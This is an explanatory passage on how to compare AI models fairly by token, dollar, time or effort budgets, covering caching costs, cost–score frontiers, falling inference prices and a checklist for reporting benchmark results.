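| Budget | What is equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The number of tokens | Text per token, computation per token, price |
| Dollars | The customer's bill | Computation, discounts, later price changes |
| Time | How long the user waits | Tokens, cost, server speed |
| Effort label | The name of the setting | Tokens, cost and time |

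Equal token budgets don't always hold equal amounts of text, because each company's tokenizer divides text differently. If one model's tokenizer produces 20% more tokens for the same text, its million-token budget holds 17% less text. When reasoning is hidden, the evaluator also has to trust the provider's token count and may not see all the work behind it, as may have been the case with o1-pro.

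A larger model also does more computation for each token, roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. LLaMA-3.3 70B is nearly nine times the size of LLaMA-3 8B. On GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens, the larger model scored 62.4% and the smaller one 41.7%. With the same amount of computation, the smaller model could generate about 2,240 tokens, and with a limit of 2,048 it scored 68.1%.

Dollar costs roughly reflect differences in model size, but they also reflect the provider's profit and any discounts. Prices can also change while the model stays the same, as with GPT-5.6 Luna, and an unreleased model such as o3-preview may have no price.

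Caching has an especially large effect on agents. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) gives this breakdown for coding tasks at low effort, using the list prices of Kimi K3.

| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 6.6% | 89.9% | 3.6% |
| Share of cost | 19.6% | 26.8% | 53.6% |

Cached input makes up nine-tenths of the tokens but only about a quarter of the cost. With this mix, a dollar would buy about four times as many tokens as the APEX-Accounting formula allows, because that formula has no cache discount and is based on a larger share of output. Accounting tasks may have a different mix, but the caps in that study probably limited spending to less than the stated dollar amounts.

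Caching can change which of two models costs less. Suppose one model uses 900,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens on a task, while another uses 300,000 and 60,000. At $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the first costs $9.50 and the second $6.00. If all the input came from the cache at $1 per million, the first would cost $1.40 and the second $3.30. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves more generally that the ratio of input to output prices can determine which of two tasks costs more.

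Comparing models at equal time suits users with a deadline, but the models' costs can differ widely. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same harness and the same time limits, between 2 and 12 hours, on 36 research and engineering tasks. The average cost per task ranged from $3.90 for LongCat-2.0 to $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures don't include cache discounts, so the actual bills were probably lower.

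A time limit would also change the accounting comparison. On the main APEX-Accounting leaderboard, where every model had 5 million tokens, the median run took 20.5 minutes for Fable 5 and 76.1 minutes for Muse Spark 1.1. A 30-minute limit would cut off most runs by Muse Spark 1.1, the model that wins at $5.

Comparing models by effort label does the least to equalize the resources they use. The same leaderboard ran Fable 5 at max, Muse Spark 1.1 at xhigh, Grok 4.5 at high and GPT-5.6 Sol at max in pro mode. These settings are sensible for finding each model's best result, but they don't give the models equal resources.

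The best unit depends on the reader's purpose. Someone buying a service needs to compare models by dollars, and perhaps by time. A researcher comparing training methods on models of the same size with the same tokenizer can use tokens. Neither tokens nor dollars are suitable for comparing how efficiently different models use computation, and computation is hard to estimate because companies rarely publish the size of their models.

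### The cost frontier

Evaluators can avoid choosing a single budget by plotting every result's score against its cost. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard rule that one result dominates another if it scores higher at no greater cost, or costs less without scoring lower. The results that no other result dominates form the cost frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, which ARC Prize's leaderboard shows too.

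At the $50 cap, Fable 5 scores 3 points higher than Muse Spark 1.1 but costs more, so both could be on the cost-score frontier. The choice between them depends on whether the 3 points are worth the extra cost to the user.

Whether one model dominates another can depend on how the evaluator combines several runs. Li and colleagues ran each model three times on every task and scored the results from 0 to 1. On the best of the three runs, GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50 per run and GLM-5.2 scored 0.757 at $33.00, so GPT-5.5 dominates with a higher score at a lower cost. But GLM-5.2 has the higher average over the three runs, about 0.68 compared with 0.66, so neither model dominates by that measure.

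Small chance differences in score can also move a model on or off the frontier. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models 80 times on each question of four mathematics contests. On the hardest contest, which had 30 questions, the average Kendall's τ between the ranking from one run and the ranking from all 80 was 0.79, so about 20 of the 190 pairs of models were in the wrong order. Pooling the four contests raised τ to about 0.87.

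A dominated model can still be worth using because it may be faster, or better at something the benchmark doesn't test. Gundlach and colleagues mention this as a possible reason prices fell more slowly across all models than among those on the frontier.

### Cheaper scores and costlier records

The frontier moves as companies release new models. An evaluator can measure how much the price of a fixed score has fallen, or how much the best available score now costs. Gundlach and colleagues did both for GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and a set of mock AIME exams, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens used in each benchmark run by the lowest price on offer, then fitted this regression:

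log(cost of the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × time

The regression uses the log-odds of the score because the score can't go below 0% or above 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in cost over time at a fixed score.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

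The researchers summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall in costs per year. The SWE-bench Verified estimate is based on 13 data points, and its interval includes an increase in costs. They attribute a roughly threefold fall per year to better algorithms, after adjusting for cheaper hardware and looking only at open models, where competition keeps profits low.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends are possible because the best models use more computation to reach scores that no earlier model could. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement needs 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

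When Gundlach and colleagues held cost fixed, frontier models improved about half as fast on GPQA Diamond, so some of the progress came from spending more. The effect was smaller on the other two benchmarks. It disappears on GPQA Diamond if the regression includes only the seven record-setting models, but seven results are too few to separate the effect of time from that of cost.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured the price per token instead of the cost of a benchmark and found a much slower fall. It combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on 64 benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of the same model fell by about 7% a year, while the price per token at a fixed level of capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%). Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model, so nearly all of the improvement came from new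 models that offered more capability at similar prices.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Unit | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, same model | The model | Token | 1.07 times |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | Estimated capability | Token | 1.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score | Benchmark run | 5 to 10 times |

These figures measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues' main estimate follows models on the cost frontier, while Zhu estimates how prices relate to capability across the whole market. The periods also differ, and Zhu found no further fall between January and July 2026. It also matters whether cost is measured per token or per task. If the price per token falls by 40% but a newer model uses twice as many tokens, a task costs 20% more.

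Zhu also tried to measure the cost of a completed task but could not establish that it had fallen. His data were unlikely to settle the question, because he had only one measurement of each model's token use, from mid-2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 each year. Zhu says this estimate tracks the cost of completing tasks since 2023. His own data cover only 14 of the 87 models on the estimate's cost frontier, so they can't confirm or refute it.

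All these estimates assume that a given benchmark score means the same thing from year to year. If newer models have seen the questions in training, they look more capable than they are, and the price of capability seems to fall faster than it does. Zhu found signs of this in six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on his scale. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged but greatly reduced the estimated fall in price under two of his three methods.

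### How long high costs last

The two price trends explain why Toby Ord and Epoch AI disagree. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points out that forecasts based on the length of tasks AI agents can complete leave out the cost of those tasks.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his wider argument as follows.

1. More reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs.
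2. Users must then pay for those longer outputs every time, whereas a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users.
3. Reinforcement learning on its own gives poor returns. On OpenAI's o1 charts, the line for training is about half as steep as the line for thinking time, so matching a hundredfold increase in thinking would take about 10,000 times as much training.

Epoch AI agrees that high costs can matter at first but doubts that they last. In its main example, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million in December. Token use fell by a factor of about 9, but the cost fell by a factor of only about 3 because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of about 5 over a full year, at the bottom of Epoch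 AI's rough estimate of 5 to 10.

At the faster end of that range, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. At the slower end, it would cost $10,000 and then $2,000. Epoch AI warns that the fall in cost may slow because very small models may never be good general agents. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of small models that learned by imitating larger ones. Epoch AI is also sceptical of the 10,000-fold figure because it rests on a few points from the unlabelled o1 charts and because training methods have probably improved since.

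Whether the burden lasts depends on what a user wants to buy. Suppose the record score costs $100 per task in the first year, each new record costs three times as much as the last, and the price of any fixed score falls fivefold each year. Both rates are at the slow end of Gundlach and colleagues' ranges.

| Year | This year's record | Last year's record | Record from two years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
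| 1 | $100 | | |
| 2 | $300 | $20 | |
| 3 | $900 | $60 | $4 |

By the third year, reaching the first year's score costs $4, as Epoch AI would expect. Always using the best model costs nine times as much as it did at the start, which is closer to Ord's concern. Staying a year behind the record is much cheaper, but that cost also triples every year.

Ord found moderate evidence that the best AI agents are becoming more expensive per hour of human work they replace, but Redwood Research disputes that costs are rising relative to human labor. Redwood compared the AI cost of each task with what a person would charge for it and found that the ratio did not increase from one leading model to the next. When it capped AI spending at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks that models could complete still doubled about every three months.

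### What a published score should state

Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to publish the price and resources behind their scores. Combined with UK AISI's advice on submissions and feedback, and with the cases in which a missing detail made scores hard to compare, this suggests a minimum list:

- **Model and settings.** The exact version, provider and test date, with the effort level, any pro mode and any thinking budget. "Default" is not enough.
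- **Limits.** The output limit, total token budget, time limit and cost cap, with a note of which tokens count and whether the model could see the limit.
- **Unfinished answers.** The share of responses that reached each limit or never came back, and how the evaluator scored them.
- **Attempts.** The number of attempts or submissions per task, any feedback between them, and how the evaluator chose or combined the answers.
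- **Harness.** The tools, any compaction, and whether the model kept its reasoning between calls.
- **Tokens used.** The average per task for new input, cached input and output, including hidden reasoning.
- **Cost per task.** The prices, their date and any discounts.
- **Uncertainty.** The number of tasks and a margin of error. When comparing two models or settings on the same tasks, the margin should be for the difference between them.

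Token counts are especially useful because readers can apply new prices to them later, as ARC Prize did twice for o3-preview.
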